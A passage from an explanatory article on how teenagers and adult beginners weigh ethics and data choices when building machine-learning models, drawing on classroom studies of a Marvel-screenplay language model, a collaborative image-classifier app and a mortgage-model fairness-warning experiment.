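The researchers interpret these contradictions through an "in-pieces" view of learning. *Investigating Youth's Technical and Ethical Understanding of Generative Language Models* (Morales-Navarro, 2025) traces the idea to Andrea diSessa's research on how people understand physics. diSessa argued that everyday knowledge is a collection of fragments and that the situation affects which ones a person uses. Later researchers applied similar ideas to justice and responsibility, and to people's beliefs about how social media feeds work.

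A rival view is that beginners hold a coherent but mistaken theory, which a teacher has to replace. The two views suggest different lessons for someone like Drummer Boy. He asked Shark, "What if you get sued for the other people's lyrics?" but a few minutes later said that anyone could use the internet recipes in his own project. If he had a coherent theory that everything online is free to use, he would not have warned Shark. On the in-pieces view, he already knows that copyright matters but needs practice noticing when it applies to him.

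US copyright law generally protects song lyrics but not a plain list of ingredients, so Drummer Boy may have been partly right both times, though he did not give this reason.

More broadly, the teenagers found it fairly easy to see the limits of other teams' projects, but often emphasised efficiency when discussing their own. The in-pieces view can explain this, but so can the ordinary tendency to go easier on one's own work. The researchers had adopted the in-pieces view before they analysed the recordings, so the study illustrates the view without testing it. To test it, researchers could ask each teenager the same question about several projects, including their own, and see whether the answers depended on the kind of data or on who had built the model. Under either explanation, it makes sense for teams to question each other.

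### A decision about Marvel scripts

In an earlier case, a team recognised an ethical problem and carried on. *Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025) describes a workshop for 35 pupils at an American public school, and follows three of them, called Dillpickle, Optimus and Cyclops, as they built a model to write Marvel screenplays.

The three decided to use scripts from their favourite films and debated whether to include Spider-Man and the Hulk. They needed at least 75,000 tokens. Cyclops found that the script for *Iron Man* had 30,000 and the sequel's only 15,000, so he kept adding films until the total reached 80,050.

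While the team was preparing the scripts, a researcher asked what they thought about training a model on data without its creators' permission. Optimus said the team couldn't use the scripts because they were under copyright. Dillpickle thought the creators should get some credit. Cyclops first answered, "Sure, why not?", but later agreed that the creators should get credit. He also imagined selling a script to Marvel and having to explain how some 15-year-olds had written it.

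The three pupils used the scripts anyway. They could have used out-of-copyright text, since the class had just looked at small models trained on Jane Austen, Shakespeare and *Moby-Dick*. But they wanted a Marvel model, and the activity required a minimum amount of text without requiring them to settle whether they had permission to use it. An engineer who must meet an accuracy target but can skip the ethics discussion is in a similar position.

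The researchers chose this team because its records were the most complete, so the team may not be typical. Making a few pages of amusing nonsense for a class is also much less serious than selling a product trained on the same scripts. A teacher who wanted the discussion to affect the model could have asked each team, before training, to write down whose text it was using and why that was acceptable.

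### Building a dataset together

Beginners may also overlook a problem because they see only their own data. *Co-ML* (Tseng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) describes a tablet app that lets several people add photographs to one dataset, train an image classifier and examine its mistakes. The researchers, most of them at Apple, studied 18 participants aged 15 to 18, who worked in teams of three at a two-week summer camp for girls and non-binary teenagers.

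One team was building a model to recognise leftover food. A member noticed that her photographs of avocados showed her hand holding the fruit, while her teammates' photographs of onions and tomatoes showed no hands. The team then photographed every food with and without a hand. Another team discovered a similar problem only after training its model. Only its photographs of oranges included hands, so the model identified anything in a hand as an orange.

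An engineer similarly has to notice when a group is missing from her data. If a job-screening model has learned mostly from men's CVs, someone has to look through the examples to notice that few are from women. The app makes this easier by showing everyone's photographs together. It also saves test photographs and shows which ones the latest model gets wrong. Most beginners' tools lacked this feature, so users tested a model by briefly trying it out and could easily forget its failures.

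Two teams came to prefer collecting more photographs for the categories their model struggled with, rather than the same number for every category. They called this "equity over equality". In a houseplant project, orchids made up only 8.7 per cent of the training photographs because the model recognised them easily, while pothos, a leafy plant that it confused with succulents, made up 29.7 per cent. This is a useful lesson for fairness work because equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal results.

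But the participants applied the lesson to plants and clothing labels, and the study doesn't show whether they would apply it to people. It also had no comparison group whose members worked alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from collaboration. Most participants had attended the organisers' earlier coding camps, so they may have been better prepared than an ordinary class.

### A warning at the moment of choice

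An experiment from 2026 gives clearer evidence that a tool's design affects the models that beginners build. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, asked adults without specialist training to build a model that predicted mortgage decisions. The participants chose features and a type of model from menus and had ten minutes to get the best performance they could. (The paper gives the time as five minutes in another passage.)

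The researchers randomly assigned participants to two versions of the tool. One showed only standard performance measures. The other also displayed a warning about possible bias whenever someone selected race, gender or ethnicity as a feature, though the person could ignore it. After training, this version showed a chart of the model's true positive rate for each group, here the share of approved borrowers whom the model also approved.

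| Average result | Performance measures only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features used, out of three | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Largest gap in true positive rates between groups | 14.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of their own model, out of 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be. With only 17 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the additions left the tool just as easy to use. The results are compatible with a loss of up to about 12 points. The researchers also excluded 14 of their 48 recruits for failing attention checks or not following instructions, which could have made the groups less comparable.

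In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, by contrast, a general reminder about bias did little to reduce it. The warning in the mortgage tool may have worked better because it appeared just as people were choosing a feature, or because the chart showed them the consequences. Participants who got the warning also got the chart, so the mortgage experiment can't separate their effects. The tasks in the two experiments were also very different.

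The participants with the fairer models did not consider them more acceptable, and may have considered them less acceptable. Li and Toxtli-Hernández suggest that seeing the gaps made participants more cautious. If so, a school that judged such a tool by pupils' confidence could wrongly conclude that it had failed. But the experiment didn't test whether participants had learned anything they would use without the warning. They might have taken the warning as an instruction. The results also don't include the accuracy of the two groups' models, so it is unclear whether the fairer models performed worse overall.

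### Why professionals and beginners have similar difficulties

Morales-Navarro and colleagues write that the difficulties professionals face are "also present" when young people learn computing. They do not claim that one group's difficulties cause the other's, and none of these studies tests whether they do. The similarity has at least three possible explanations.

Beginners' tools may copy the priorities of professional ones. Both usually put performance first, and the mortgage experiment suggests that this affects what people build. But professionals also have habits that would help beginners. The consultants Yang and colleagues interviewed were much more careful than the non-experts about what an accuracy figure meant. School tools have left out some of these habits, such as keeping a separate set of test data.

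Teachers may also lack training and materials. Kuskova, Howell and colleagues (2026) report in *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* that many American high school teachers have had little formal training in AI. The researchers' university therefore supplied an ethics course to 12 schools with many pupils from low-income families. University students led weekly online discussions, and the schools' teachers ran the classes. Nearly 180 pupils completed the course, and those who answered a survey said it had made them think critically about responsible AI.

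This suggests that outside help can bring AI ethics to schools that couldn't easily teach it alone. But the survey recorded only opinions, and pupils studied cases such as hiring and surveillance instead of building models. Teachers who want pupils to build models need more than lesson plans. At Dillpickle's school, administrators had blocked the part of the computers that pupils needed to train their models, so a researcher had to train the models for them.

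A shortage of materials is a weaker explanation for the results of Morales-Navarro and Kafai's review. Of the 40 studies in which pupils mainly worked with data, 26 introduced a new tool, so their researchers could create materials. Most of the 40 still left ethics out, perhaps because the researchers had too little time or did not think of ethics as part of learning to build a model.

The third explanation is that schools teach computing as a value-neutral subject. Morales-Navarro and colleagues support this by citing a 2025 review of research on critical AI literacy by Veldhuis and colleagues, and Ko's *It Is Time for More Critical CS Education* (2020). Ko argues that the links between computing and injustice seem invisible to many people, including some of those harmed, and calls for teaching that is more sceptical about computing's effects. If pupils learn that a program is either correct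 or incorrect, they have little reason to ask whom it might harm.

India's idea that a system merely gives users what they ask for is consistent with this explanation. But Carly Netting, who manages youth programmes at the science centre and helped to write the 2026 study, told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, that many students came with fears or biases about AI that they had picked up online or from teachers. These students already knew that AI could be harmful, but they may have needed help connecting this to a choice about their own data.

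Of the three explanations, value-neutral teaching probably best explains why some lessons omit ethics altogether, while the design of tools better explains why people who know about bias still build biased models. Professionals and beginners may also have the same difficulty for a simpler reason. A tool can display accuracy within seconds, but to find out about harm, someone has to imagine or ask the people affected. This would be true even if schools and companies had no influence on each other.

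Researchers could test these explanations by giving similar classes the same model to build and randomly varying one thing at a time: what the tool displays, what materials the teacher has, or whether the introduction presents the task as purely technical. They could then compare the classes by the models they built and what pupils said about them. The mortgage experiment varied the tool's display in this way, but with adults.

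### What is easier in a classroom

A class has no product to launch and no investors to satisfy, so a teacher can let a team spend an extra day on its data or abandon its idea. Students can also test corrections quickly. The image classifiers in the Co-ML study took about five to ten seconds to train, and teams retrained them an average of 40 times.

Pupils can also know their data better than most engineers do, since engineers often work with data that somebody else collected. Butterfly could tell that Nigerian food was missing from a recipe collection, and the person who photographed the avocados knew why there was a hand in the picture.

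However, lessons also have deadlines. The workshop teams had to present their models on the fifth day, and the summer camp teams had nine and a half hours to finish theirs. A teacher who gives marks only for a model's performance would also bring back the incentive to put performance first, which the classroom otherwise avoids.

The main disadvantage of a classroom is that the harm is usually imaginary. Nobody depended on the recipes or lost a job because of the screenplays, so the teenagers never had to answer to anyone their models had hurt. Morales-Navarro planned to have the same sixteen teenagers also test ChatGPT, by choosing a harmful behaviour to look for and asking it many related questions. They could test each other's models the same way. A teacher could also give a model to another class that hadn't chosen the data, and ask the students who it works badly for.
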